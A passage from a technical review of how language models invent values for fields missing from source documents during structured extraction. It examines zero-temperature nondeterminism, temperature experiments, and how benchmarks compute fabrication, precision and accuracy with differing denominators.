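Retries are common. Verma tested nine OpenAI and Anthropic models, allowing up to three retries and setting the temperature to zero for models that accept the setting. Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 failed validation, mostly because of formatting, length limits and badly formed identifiers. No model put null in a text field that didn't allow it, but Verma didn't check whether the values were correct. In PhantomFill, all 40 of Haiku's refusals to fill in the form about the posts would have failed a validator, but Usman didn't test how the model would respond to an error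 message. So neither experiment measures how often a model replaces a rejected null with an invented value.

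## What experiments found when temperature was varied

Even at zero temperature, a model can produce different records from the same document on different runs. A small difference in fabrication between two temperatures may therefore come from how the computer ran the model rather than from the temperature.

### Why output can vary at zero temperature

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives the example of adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰. The result is 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, but doing the subtraction first gives 0.1. The post also reports that adding the same eight numbers in many random orders produced 102 different totals.

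The main cause of varying output is the batch size, which is the number of requests a server handles together. A model computes its logits from a huge number of additions, and the batch size affects the order in which the server does them. A hospital could therefore send the same clinic note twice and get slightly different logits because the server was busier the second time. Another common explanation is that processors working in parallel finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab found this incomplete, since repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU) gave exactly the same result each time.

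Such small differences change the greedy output only when the top two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded one case in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The gap between the two logits shrank from about 0.125 to almost nothing. The models were running in BF16, a common 16-bit format in which numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If the logits were in that range, a single rounding step could explain the change.

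In an extraction task, a field with a value–null margin of 0.05 might contain a date on one run and null on the next, while a field with a margin of 3 would contain a date on both runs.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much token probabilities vary. They ran four models 50 times per setting, with different batch sizes and four kinds of processor. About 90% of the probabilities they tracked varied by less than 0.01%, and only about 1% varied by as much as 5%. Probabilities near 0 or 1 barely moved, while those in between moved much more, although the logits varied by similar amounts throughout. The softmax formula explains this. With two candidates and a margin of $D$, the probability $p$ of the first changes at the rate

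$$\frac{dp}{dD} = p(1-p)$$

A change of 0.1 in the margin moves a probability of 50% by about 2.5 percentage points, but a probability of 99% by only about 0.1 points, because the effect of a small change is proportional to $p(1-p)$. Fu and colleagues point out that rounding can change the order of the tokens, while temperature never does.

A difference in one token can change the rest of the answer. The software developer Vincent Schmalbach summarizes a test in which Thinking Machines Lab asked a Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at zero temperature. The first 102 tokens were the same every time. Then 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". In total, the test produced 80 distinct answers.

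Rounding is more likely to change a long answer than a short one. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that writes out long reasoning, accuracy on AIME'24 had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 setups, or fewer than three of the test's 30 problems. For two models that don't reason first, the standard deviation was under 2 points. Switching to the more precise 32-bit format FP32 removed nearly all the variation. An extracted date is only a few tokens long, so rounding is less likely to change it than a page of reasoning, but a record with hundreds of fields has more places where two tokens can be nearly tied.

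### Making an invented value repeatable

Engineers can remove the variation by rewriting the kernels, the small programs that do a model's arithmetic on the processor, so that they add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With such kernels, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version for SGLang, a program for running language models. In tests of 50 runs each, Qwen3-8B produced up to 18 different outputs for one prompt without the deterministic mode and one with it. The mode made the model about 34% slower on average, and LMSYS recommends it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

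Deterministic kernels don't make fabrication rarer, because nothing in them favors null. Suppose that in 20 absent fields, null and an invented value are so nearly tied that rounding decides between them, and on a typical run the model invents a value in 10. With ordinary kernels, a different 10 might be wrong each time, whereas deterministic kernels make the same fields wrong on every run, and there is no reason to expect fewer than 10. Fields where the invented value leads by a large margin are wrong with either kind of kernel.

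Repeatability still helps developers, who can reproduce an invented date and investigate it. But Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that a single repeatable output hides how uncertain the model was. Their claim that deterministic inference "kills" a range of abilities goes well beyond what matters for extraction, but the point about uncertainty applies because a date that was only slightly more probable than null looks the same in the record as one that was far more probable. They also distinguish identical output from output with the same meaning, such as the same date in another format.

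Customers of hosted services usually can't choose the kernels. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) notes that fixing the seed usually can't remove this kind of variation either, because the seed controls only the random draw. According to Joshi and colleagues, OpenAI warns that identical requests may give slightly different outputs and supplies a "system fingerprint" to help developers notice when its setup changes.

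Customers often can't set the temperature. Google and Anthropic have removed the setting from some recent models, and the University of Maryland notes list GPT-5 among the models without it. Most experiments on temperature therefore use older models or models that researchers can run themselves.

### Thirty-five models at four temperatures

The largest test of temperature and fabrication is *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, by JV Roig of Kamiwaza AI. Roig tested 35 open-weight models with 1 billion to 480 billion parameters. Each model answered questions at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, with eight runs per setting.

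Roig started with a database of invented facts and used templates to turn it into documents, without a language model. Most benchmarks instead start with documents and pay people to work out the right answers. Because Roig's database determines what the documents contain and leave out, a program can score the answers. The models can't have seen the documents in training, and no human annotator can overlook a value.

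Some questions ask for facts found in one document, and others require combining several documents. Two other kinds test for fabrication. The first asks about an entity that no document mentions, for example the admission date of a patient who isn't in any note. The second asks for an optional field that a particular document lacks, such as the admission date in the clinic note. The fabrication rate is the share of these two kinds of question that the model gets wrong.

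The results below are for 32,000 tokens of documents, the shortest length tested. They compare the rates at zero temperature on two kinds of processor with the model's lowest rate at any temperature on any processor.

| Model | T = 0, NVIDIA H200 | T = 0, AMD MI300X | Lowest at any temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 5.7% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| GLM 4.6 | 8.7% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
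| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 14.9% | 13.0% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 22.8% | 20.2% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3 235B, 8-bit version | 25.3% | 24.3% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.9% | 28.6% | 26.5% |

At zero temperature, DeepSeek V3 fabricated about 18 times as often as GLM 4.5 on the H200 GPU. Across all 35 models, each model's lowest fabrication rate ranged from 1.2% for GLM 4.5 to 78.3% for Granite 4.0 H Tiny, a small IBM model, with a median of about 25%.

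A model could be good at finding values and still invent them often. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B each answered at least 90% of the single-document questions correctly at their best settings, but the lowest fabrication rate was 3.4% for GLM and 49.5% for Llama.

These rates don't transfer directly to forms. The models answered questions instead of filling in a schema, and Roig combines questions about missing entities with those about missing fields. A model might detect a patient missing from every document more easily than a single date missing from a note. All the documents were in English, and the test didn't include the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

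### Whether a higher temperature reduces fabrication

Roig compared fabrication rates at different temperatures for 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. A temperature of zero gave the lowest rate in 42 of them, and a higher temperature did in the other 48. From this, Roig concludes that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models and that setting the temperature to zero can increase it.

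The count doesn't support that advice, because it compares one setting with three combined. If temperature made no difference and there were no ties, each of the four settings would do best in about a quarter of the 90 combinations, or 22 or 23. Zero did best in 42. The remaining 48 average out to 16 for each of the three higher settings.

The 48 wins also count whichever of 0.4, 0.7 and 1 turned out best, but a developer has to choose a temperature before seeing the results. They therefore don't show how often switching from 0 to, say, 0.7 would help. For overall accuracy, a temperature of 0 was best in 54 of the 90 combinations.

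But the 42 wins don't show that zero is generally the safest choice either. Suppose fabrication rises steadily with temperature in half the combinations and falls steadily in the other half. Zero would then be the best setting in 45 of the 90 combinations and the worst in the rest. The actual count is close to that and fits the arithmetic of the value–null margin, under which greedy decoding should reduce fabrication in some cases and increase it in others.

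The combinations aren't independent, since a model tested at three document lengths on two kinds of processor can count six times. Some also had ties between temperatures. For example, DeepSeek V3.1 on the MI300X had a fabrication rate of 14.38% at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.7.

Most of the differences are small, and their size matters more to a developer than the number of wins. For the seven models in the table, choosing the best temperature lowered fabrication by at most 2.1 percentage points compared with the better of the two zero-temperature results. For GLM 4.5 Air and GLM 4.6, temperature zero already matched the lowest rate. Even these gains may be partly luck, because the lowest of several noisy results tends to be low by chance.

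In Roig's data, two H200 servers running Qwen3 235B at zero temperature had fabrication rates of 24.01% and 21.63%, with nothing deliberately changed between them. That 2.38-point difference from noise is larger than any of the gains from temperature in the table.

DeepSeek V3.1's fabrication rate varied much more. On the H200, it was 6.35% at zero temperature and rose to 8.43% at higher temperatures. On the MI300X, it was 14.38% at zero temperature, more than twice the H200 rate. Roig suspects that different versions of the serving software caused this gap, which appeared only at 32,000 tokens. If so, the software version affected this model's fabrication rate more than temperature did.

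Smaller tests don't settle the question. *Grounded Optimization* (2026) used GPT-4.1-nano to rewrite personal documents and counted the hallucinations its software detected. Without safeguards, the average fell from 2.48 per output at zero temperature to 1.80 at a temperature of 1. With all safeguards on, it rose from 0.12 to 0.24. The totals imply only 25 outputs per setting. The drop without safeguards is about as large as the standard error of each average, roughly 0.6 to 0.8, and the rise with safeguards is from three detected hallucinations to six.

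In the resampling test by Huang and colleagues, described earlier, the models mostly replaced one invented answer with another at higher temperatures. This suggests one reason why changing the temperature may have so little effect.

### Long documents and endless repetition

Roig also tested 26 of the models with 128,000 tokens of documents and 11 with 200,000. Longer documents increased fabrication far more than temperature did for most models. These are the lowest rates that three of them achieved at any temperature:

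| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 12.2% | 16.9% | 27.5% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |

At 32,000 tokens, 7 of the 35 models had a rate below 10%, and at 200,000 tokens, none of the 11 did. A few models had lower rates on longer documents. Llama 3.1 8B went from 40.0% to 32.2% between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, but its overall accuracy fell by 10 points. Even the shortest length, roughly 19,000 to 26,000 words, is far longer than a short clinic note, so the figures are more relevant to extracting fields from a patient's whole file.

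Temperature had a much clearer effect on endless repetition, in which a model keeps generating text until it reaches the maximum length. Roig measured this by counting the answers that reached that length.

| Model and document length | T = 0 | T = 0.4 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128,000 tokens | 14.05% | 10.64% | 6.34% | 2.05% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B, 200,000 tokens | 4.80% | 4.21% | 3.00% | 1.82% |
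| GLM 4.6, 200,000 tokens | 4.64% | 3.79% | 2.15% | 0.14% |
| GLM 4.7, 200,000 tokens | 2.59% | 1.57% | 0.34% | 0.05% |

In eight of the ten models with a noticeable repetition problem, repetition became less common with every increase in temperature. According to Roig, once a repeated phrase becomes the most probable continuation, greedy decoding keeps choosing it, while sampling can draw a different token and break the loop. At 32,000 tokens, most models had almost no such failures at any temperature.

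An extraction system can easily detect this failure because a record that stops halfway through a loop is usually invalid JSON, which a validator will reject. The same check misses an invented admission date because the record is still valid JSON.

### Extraction from clinical trial abstracts

Windisch, Dennstädt and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Temperature on Extracting Information From Clinical Trial Publications*, tested how temperature affects extraction. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini the abstracts of 996 randomized trials and asked how many people each trial had randomized. The prompt allowed the models to add up the group sizes if the abstract gave no total, and instructed them to return null if no information was available. They ran the test at nine temperatures from 0 to 2.

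The table gives results for GPT-4o. Windisch and colleagues calculated accuracy only for answers their program could read as a number. Multiplying the first two columns gives the share of all 996 abstracts that received an accurate answer.

| Temperature | Gave a readable number | Within 1% of the true number, of those | Within 1%, of all abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 94.1% | 92.9% |
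| 1 | 98.8% | 93.7% | 92.6% |
| 1.5 | 98.7% | 93.4% | 92.2% |
| 2 | 89.2% | 95.3% | 85.0% |

Temperature hardly affected accuracy between 0 and 1.5. GPT-4o mini's answers were within 1% of the true number 92.7% of the time at a temperature of 0 and 92.9% of the time at 1. At a temperature of 2, many of GPT-4o's answers became unreadable, and the rest appear more accurate only for that reason. Windisch and colleagues suggest that harder abstracts were more likely to produce unreadable answers.

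Some of the unreadable answers began with a plausible number and continued with nonsense in several languages. Windisch and colleagues point out that forcing the model to follow a format might turn such answers into well-formed but wrong ones, which would be harder to notice.

This experiment is good evidence that temperature makes little difference when a document contains the answer. It is much weaker evidence about absent fields, because nearly every abstract of a randomized trial gives the number of participants or enough information to calculate it. Suppose 20 of the 996 abstracts lacked this information, and the model invented a number for 5 of them at one temperature and for 15 at another. The fabrication rate among those 20 would triple, from 25% to 75%, but the share of all abstracts with an invented number would rise only from 0.5% to 1.5%.

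The scoring also favored guesses over null. When an abstract didn't make the number clear, the annotators looked it up in the full publication. A guess that happened to match the publication counted as correct, but the program left null answers out of the accuracy figures, even though null was right for the text the model had received.

In a second task, GPT-4o had to decide whether each of 900 publications reported a randomized trial. In its readable answers, the model never missed a trial at any temperature. It wrongly labeled about 39 other publications as trials at zero temperature and nearly as many, about 36, at a temperature of 1. These totals don't show whether it mislabeled the same publications at both settings.

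Newer extraction tests are small, but they also show little effect of temperature on accuracy. In *Automating API Documentation from Crowdsourced Knowledge* (2026), GPT-4o extracted and summarized information about 10 programming interfaces, twice at temperature zero and twice at 0.5. Human labelers judged 95.3% and 93.9% of the content correct in the runs at zero, and 95.7% and 94.5% in the runs at 0.5. Accuracy differed more between runs at the same temperature than between the averages for the two temperatures.

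*Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) comes closer to testing absent values. The experiment had GPT-4o and a Llama model extract the sentences that made a document inconsistent, and combined several sampled answers. When the document contained an inconsistency, the models extracted about as many sentences at a temperature of 1 as at 0.5. When it didn't, they generally extracted more at the higher temperature, although there was nothing to find. Overall performance stayed about the same, so a higher temperature can add unsupported output without lowering the overall score. The extra sentences came from the document, so they resemble misplaced values more than invented ones, and the experiment didn't include zero temperature.

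*An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (2026) describes software that extracts data on solar cells from research papers. The software uses greedy decoding, the equivalent of zero temperature, for every extraction. It still runs automatic checks afterward, partly because models sometimes invent plausible numbers.

### When greedy decoding does best

The strongest results in favor of greedy decoding come from questions about images. *Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared greedy decoding with six kinds of sampling on three models and three benchmarks. In 24 of 27 comparisons, greedy decoding beat the best sampling method by more than the variation between runs. On ChartQA, which asks about charts, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model got 83.1% right with greedy decoding, 76.1% when sampling at temperature 1 and 48.3%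 at temperature 2.

Their explanation starts from the expected accuracy of sampling. Let $q(a)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $a$, and $p(a)$ the probability that this answer is correct. Then

$$\text{accuracy of sampling} = \sum_a q(a)\,p(a)$$

This is a weighted average of the values of $p(a)$, so it can't exceed the largest. If the model's top answer is also the one most likely to be correct, always choosing it is at least as good as sampling. Chen and colleagues prove that greedy decoding is optimal among the sampling methods they consider if the model's confidence is close enough to its real accuracy. They give conditions that are sufficient but not necessary, and that a developer can check on a small labeled set.

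Sampling beat greedy decoding in only one case, with LLaVA-1.5, an older model whose confidence in its top answers was less reliable. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions, the model got 35.7% right with one sampling method and 34.8% with greedy decoding.

The argument depends on the model's top answer being the one most likely to be correct. That isn't true of the admission date in the clinic note example, so success on charts doesn't guarantee success on absent fields.

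Sampling can also cause omissions. Chen and colleagues examined 177 ChartQA questions that the model answered correctly with greedy decoding but got wrong with sampling. Most errors were wrong numbers, but in some cases the model replaced a correct number with "Unanswerable". Because greedy decoding got all 177 questions right, the sample couldn't include any case in which sampling corrected an invented answer.

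Chen and colleagues measured hallucination separately, on 96 items from a benchmark called MM-HallBench. With greedy decoding and with beam search, neither of which involves a random draw, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model hallucinated on 34% of the items. With the sampling methods, it hallucinated on 35% to 43%. The best of these was behind greedy decoding by only about one item.

For models that reason before answering, Chen and colleagues propose sampling the reasoning and then choosing the final answer greedily. On BLINK, a test of visual perception, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 48.3% accuracy with this method, compared with 46.1% with ordinary temperature sampling and 45.7% with greedy decoding for both stages. An extraction system could similarly sample the model's reasoning about whether the note mentions an admission, then fill in the date greedily, though Chen and colleagues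 didn't test the method on fields missing from the source text.

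## How fabrication is measured

Roig divided fabrications by the number of questions that had no answer, while Windisch and colleagues measured accuracy among the answers their program could read. These figures aren't comparable because they have different denominators. A model can have an accuracy of 94% and a fabrication rate of 40% on the same test.

### Six figures from one test

Suppose a hospital tests a model on 1,000 fields with known answers. The documents give a value for 900 of them and none for the other 100.

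| | Correct value | Wrong value | Invented value | Null |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 present fields | C = 880 | W = 15 | – | O = 5 |
| 100 absent fields | – | – | F = 40 | N = 60 |

The five omissions and the 60 correct nulls look identical in the output. These counts give six common measures:

| Measure | Formula | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication rate | F / (F + N) | 40 / 100 = 40% | When the document has no value, how often does the model give one? |
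| Fabricated share of returned values | F / (C + W + F) | 40 / 935 = 4.3% | How many of the values in the database are inventions? |
| Omission rate | O / (C + W + O) | 5 / 900 = 0.6% | How often does the model leave out a value that the document gives? |
| Precision | C / (C + W + F) | 880 / 935 = 94.1% | How many of the returned values are right? |
| Recall | C / (C + W + O) | 880 / 900 = 97.8% | How many of the document's values did the model get right? |
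| Exact-match accuracy | (C + N) / all fields | 940 / 1,000 = 94% | How many fields are right, counting correct nulls? |

Accuracy can be high despite fabrication because only a tenth of the fields are absent. The model could invent a value for all 100 of them and still be 88% accurate. Its recall would stay at 97.8% because the recall formula doesn't include F. A model that returns null for every absent field can also be 94% accurate, if it omits 45 present fields and gets 15 wrong.

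The fabrication rate is the best of these figures for comparing models or temperatures, because it doesn't depend on how many fields are absent. Someone about to use the extracted values needs the fabricated share, which does depend on how many are absent. If half the fields were absent and the model's behavior on absent and present fields stayed the same, its fabrication rate would still be 40%, but the fabricated share would rise from 4.3% to about 29%.

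A hospital may also want to know how many records are entirely correct. Suppose the 1,000 fields come from 100 records, each with nine present fields and one absent. The 40 inventions are then in 40 different records, and the other 20 errors affect up to 20 more, so between 40% and 60% of the records have no mistakes. In *LLM Structured Output Benchmarks are Riddled with Mistakes* (Goh and Mueller, 2025), GPT-5 got 97.9% of fields right on texts containing personal information, but only 46% of whole outputs.

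Overall accuracy does not measure how often a model fabricates values. In *Demystifying Funding*, Thorne, Shepherd and Maynard (2026) extracted award sizes, durations and other details from British research funding announcements. Their best setup answered 87.7% of 489 questions correctly. In 47 of its 60 errors, the model returned a value when the correct answer was null. Another 9 errors were wrong values, and 4 were omissions. Of the 47 values, 17 belonged to another field, such as the maximum duration given as the minimum. Thorne and colleagues classed the other 30, which were plausible, as hallucinations, although four of them occurred elsewhere on the page. The fabrication rate is the share of questions with no answer for which the model returned a value, so it depends on how many of the 489 had no answer. It must be at least about 10%, and would be 47% if there were 100 such questions.

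### Different denominators in published work

Some papers report the fabrication rate under another name. *From Handwriting to Structured Data* (2026), a test on handwritten forms, reports "null field accuracy", the share of empty fields that a model correctly identifies as empty. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 93%, with a hallucination rate of 7%.

The name "factual rate" is easy to misread. *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (2026) defines it as the share of filled fields for which the reference answer also has a value, which is one minus the fabricated share. In the 1,000-field test, the factual rate would be 895 of 935, or 95.7%. This includes the 15 wrong values, because a filled field counts as factual if the reference has any value for it.

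Scoring methods also differ in how they treat correct nulls. *Bundesrecht* (2026), which extracts references to German statutes, computes precision and recall without the cases where both the reference and the output are empty, as is usual in information extraction. This would exclude the 60 correct nulls, which are needed to calculate a fabrication rate. Zhang and colleagues count a correct null toward both precision and recall, and an invented value against both. For single-value fields, precision and recall then both equal accuracy. The model in the example would have a recall of 94% under their rule and 97.8% under the usual one.

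Scorers must also decide how to treat output that breaks the schema. *EviBench* (2026), a benchmark on product information, excludes it from the hallucination rate. If half of 100 outputs are invalid and 5 of the valid ones contain a violation, the rate is 10%. *EviBench* therefore advises reading the rate alongside the share of valid outputs. The rate also counts wrong values and citations of unavailable sources, so it is broader than a fabrication rate for absent fields. *RxScribe Bench* (Somil, Saini and colleagues, 2026), a test on handwritten Indian prescriptions, scores an invalid output as if the model had left every field blank, which adds omissions but no fabrications.

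### The Structured Output Benchmark

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models at temperature zero. Each model received a document, a question and a JSON schema. The test set had 5,000 records from Wikipedia passages, 209 from scanned documents and 115 from recorded meetings. The models were given transcripts of the scans and recordings, so the scores don't depend on how well a model processes images or audio.

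The benchmark has seven metrics:

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| JSON Pass Rate | Whether the output is valid JSON that fits the schema |
| Value Accuracy | The share of reference values that the output matches exactly |
| Faithfulness | The overlap in wording between output values and reference values |
| Path Recall | The share of the reference's fields that appear in the output |
| Structure Coverage | How closely the two sets of fields agree, with a penalty for extra fields |
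| Type Safety | The share of output values with the right data type |
| Perfect Response | Whether the whole output matches the reference |

"Faithfulness" here means similarity to the reference answer, which is not the same as support from the source.

Nearly all the models followed the schema on text. The median pass rate was 97.5%, and GPT-5.4 reached 99.97%, but only 48.6% of its outputs were entirely correct. The best Value Accuracy was much lower than the pass rate for every kind of source:

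| Source | Best model | Value Accuracy | JSON Pass Rate of that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | GLM-4.7 | 83.0% | 97.2% |
| Images | Gemma 4 31B | 67.2% | 99.5% |
| Audio | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.7% | 86.0% |

It would be a mistake to conclude that the best model invents 17% of its values on text. Value Accuracy is

$$\text{Value Accuracy} = \frac{|\{p \in G : \mathcal{G}[p] = \mathcal{P}[p]\}|}{|G|}$$

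where $G$ is the set of fields in the reference answer, and $\mathcal{G}[p]$ and $\mathcal{P}[p]$ are the reference value and the model's value for field $p$. Both the count and the total cover only fields in the reference. If the reference has three fields and the model gets them right but adds an invented fourth, the formula still gives 3/3. An invented value does count as an error if the reference contains the field with an explicit null, but it then looks like any other wrong value.

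An extra field can still lower the published score indirectly. On text, Singh and colleagues set a record's Value Accuracy to zero if the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) for agreement between the two sets of fields is below 0.95. If the output has all $n$ reference fields and one extra, F1 is $2n/(2n+1)$. This is 0.947 for nine reference fields and 0.952 for ten, so one invented field reduces Value Accuracy to zero in the first case but doesn't affect it in the second. For images and audio, the penalty is gradual. If the schema forbids extra fields, adding one makes the output invalid, and the record scores zero regardless.

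Exact matching also rejects correct answers that are worded differently from the reference. In a worked example, the reference gives Hal Ashby's nationality as "American" and the model writes "United States". The model gets the other two fields right, so its Value Accuracy is 2/3. Its Faithfulness is also 2/3, because the two phrases share no words. The benchmark marks "First of December" wrong when the reference has "December 1st", and it rejects correct list items if they are in a different order.

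Other mismatches are real errors. For a product's target market, one model changed "15 to 35 years" to "25 to 35", a range nobody in the meeting mentioned. Value Accuracy gives this error the same score as the reworded date. The low figure for audio therefore combines real mistakes with differences in phrasing, and meeting notes can be phrased in many ways.

Singh and colleagues also tested whether enforcing the schema during decoding changes the results, using three models on the 115 audio records:

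| Model | Value Accuracy, schema in prompt only | Value Accuracy, schema enforced | JSON Pass Rate, prompt only | JSON Pass Rate, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.7% | 27.0% | 86.0% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 19.0% | 21.2% | 77.3% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.0% | 17.3% | 86.9% | 80.8% |

Invalid outputs score zero, so a higher pass rate raises Value Accuracy even if the model reads the transcript no better. Dividing each accuracy by its pass rate gives a rough figure for valid outputs alone. With enforcement, that figure goes from 27.6% to 28.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 24.6% to 24.4% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, and from 20.7% to 21.4% for GPT-5.4. Enforcement mostly changed how many outputs were valid and had little effect on the values in them.

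The benchmark shows that models make many extraction errors at temperature zero. It tested only that temperature, and none of its seven metrics measures absent fields separately, so it can't show how often greedy decoding invents a value.

### ExtractBench and LLMStructBench

In *ExtractBench*, Ferguson and colleagues avoid the "United States" problem by attaching a scoring rule to each field in the schema. An identifier has to match exactly, an amount can differ by a small margin, and a language model judges whether two names or descriptions mean the same thing. For lists, the judging model pairs the extracted items with the reference items, then reports any that are missing or spurious.

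The benchmark has 35 documents containing 12,867 values to check. The documents range from one-page résumés to a 218-page credit agreement, and the schema for company financial reports has 369 fields. Six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic produced valid output in 107 of 210 attempts. Overall, 4.6% of fields passed. Among valid outputs, 72.9% passed, though these outputs tended to come from the easier documents. No model produced valid output for any of the seven financial reports, which account for 84% of fields scored.

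The 4.6% thus mainly measures broken output, which a validator would catch. The scoring framework can distinguish a hallucination from an omission, but the published results combine every kind of failure in one pass rate. Readers can't tell whether the 27.1% of fields that failed in valid outputs were inventions, omissions or misread numbers. The models also ran at their default settings, so the results aren't evidence about zero temperature.

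Ferguson and colleagues repeated the experiment with each provider's structured output mode. The number of valid outputs fell from 107 to 77, largely because the providers rejected the résumé schema. That schema had produced 26 valid outputs when it was only part of the prompt.

In *LLMStructBench*, Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026) tested 22 open models and GPT-4o on 995 synthetic emails, such as requests for sick leave. They don't report a temperature. Their error categories are missing keys, missing values and wrong values, with no category for a value that should have been null. They designed every email to contain all the required information, so the benchmark wasn't meant to test absent fields. One sample email, a reminder about borrowed equipment, may be an exception, because it has no borrower ID although the schema has a field for it.

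The results suggest that enforcing a schema can lead an uncertain model to give a wrong value instead of leaving it out. Passing the schema to the decoder as well as the prompt reduced the share of the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1's imperfect outputs with a missing value from 7.7% to 0.5%. But the number of imperfect outputs rose from 561 to 631, and all 631 contained a wrong value.

Tenckhoff and colleagues used a points system to choose between prompts. It deducts two points for a missing value but only one for a wrong value or an extra field, so a model that guesses when unsure loses fewer points than one that returns null. This extraction test therefore creates the same incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues criticize.

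### Knowing that a value is absent

Measuring a fabrication rate reliably requires good evidence that the fields are really absent. Human annotators can work on real documents, but they have to read a whole document to establish that it doesn't contain a value, and they have to distinguish absent fields from illegible ones. Somil and colleagues had two annotators label every prescription field as clear, partial, blurred or not visible. Any value in a "not visible" field counts as a fabrication, while leaving a blurred field blank counts as a miss, because a person could read it. The annotators agreed 96% of the time, and a reviewer settled the remaining cases without knowing who had given which answer.

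To save labor on ordinary business documents, Zhang and colleagues run several extraction systems and accept any answer, including null, that all of them give. People review only the fields where the systems disagree. This is risky for fields absent from the document, because the systems may share a mistake. If a document gave no admission date and every system entered the visit date instead, that error would become the reference answer, and a model that correctly returned null would be marked wrong. Using systems from different model families reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

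Removing the evidence from a document, as Usman did with replies and call transcripts, makes it almost certain that the value is absent and requires no annotators. But the remaining text can still reveal the value. If a hospital deleted the admission date from a discharge letter but left in that the patient went home on 14 March after four days, a model could correctly work out 10 March. Deliberately removed information may also be easier to notice than information that was never there. Usman's support tickets contain a statement that nobody transcribed the call, but a clinic note rarely includes one that there was no admission.

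The remaining approach starts with known facts and generates documents from them, as Roig did with templates. Zhang and colleagues do this for long lists, which would take people too long to label. The method becomes less reliable if a language model writes the text. Tenckhoff and colleagues had GPT-4o turn JSON records into emails, then checked the results by hand and removed or corrected mismatches. They gave up on more deeply nested records because the emails often left out important values.

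Generated documents and documents with evidence removed are good for comparing models or temperatures, because a tester can produce as many absent fields as the comparison needs. A hospital still has to annotate a sample of its own notes to learn how often a model will invent values when extracting from them.

### Wrong reference answers and biased judges

Reference answers in public benchmarks are often wrong or inconsistent. Goh and Mueller cite a financial news dataset in which certain details are labeled in some texts but not in equivalent ones. Their company, Cleanlab, sells software for finding such errors, but they also released four datasets that others can check, including two corrected versions of existing ones. Singh and colleagues estimate that about 3% of their text records still contained errors after review by people and a model.

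These errors matter most for the best models. Suppose the annotators overlooked a value in 5 of the 100 fields they marked absent, and the model in the example found all five. Its measured fabrication rate is 40%, but its real rate is 35 of 95, or 37%. A model that found the same five values and invented nothing would have a measured rate of 5% and a real rate of 0%.

Apparent fabrications are worth checking by hand because some are not the model's errors, and there are usually few to check. *ARETE* (2025), a tool that extracts species records from papers, produced 10 false positives in a test with GPT-3.5. Half of them came from text-recognition errors, not from the model.

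A program can tell whether a field contains null, so scoring absent fields doesn't require a judge. Language models are useful as judges for free text and for values that may be paraphrases, but their agreement with each other can look better than it is. The 93% agreement between Usman's two judges, for example, corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of only 0.61. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

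$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The two figures imply that $p_e$ was about 0.82, the value expected if each judge gave the more common label to 90% of the answers. Each judge would then give the rarer label to 10 answers in every 100, but they would agree on only six or seven of them. The 96% agreement between Somil and colleagues' annotators is not corrected for chance.

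A judge may also favor models that resemble it. Ferguson and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as their judge, and two Gemini models had the highest overall pass rates. Bias probably doesn't explain much of that lead, because those models also produced more valid output than most, and the judge doesn't decide validity. Among valid outputs, GPT-5 scored highest. But ruling out bias would require a second judge from another model family.

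Similar bias can enter through the reference answers. For the Structured Output Benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted answers that people then accepted or edited. Exact matching favors models that use the same words as the reference, and Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked first on audio and fourth on text. It may simply be good at the task, but the benchmark can't separate skill from similar wording.

### Models that always answer null

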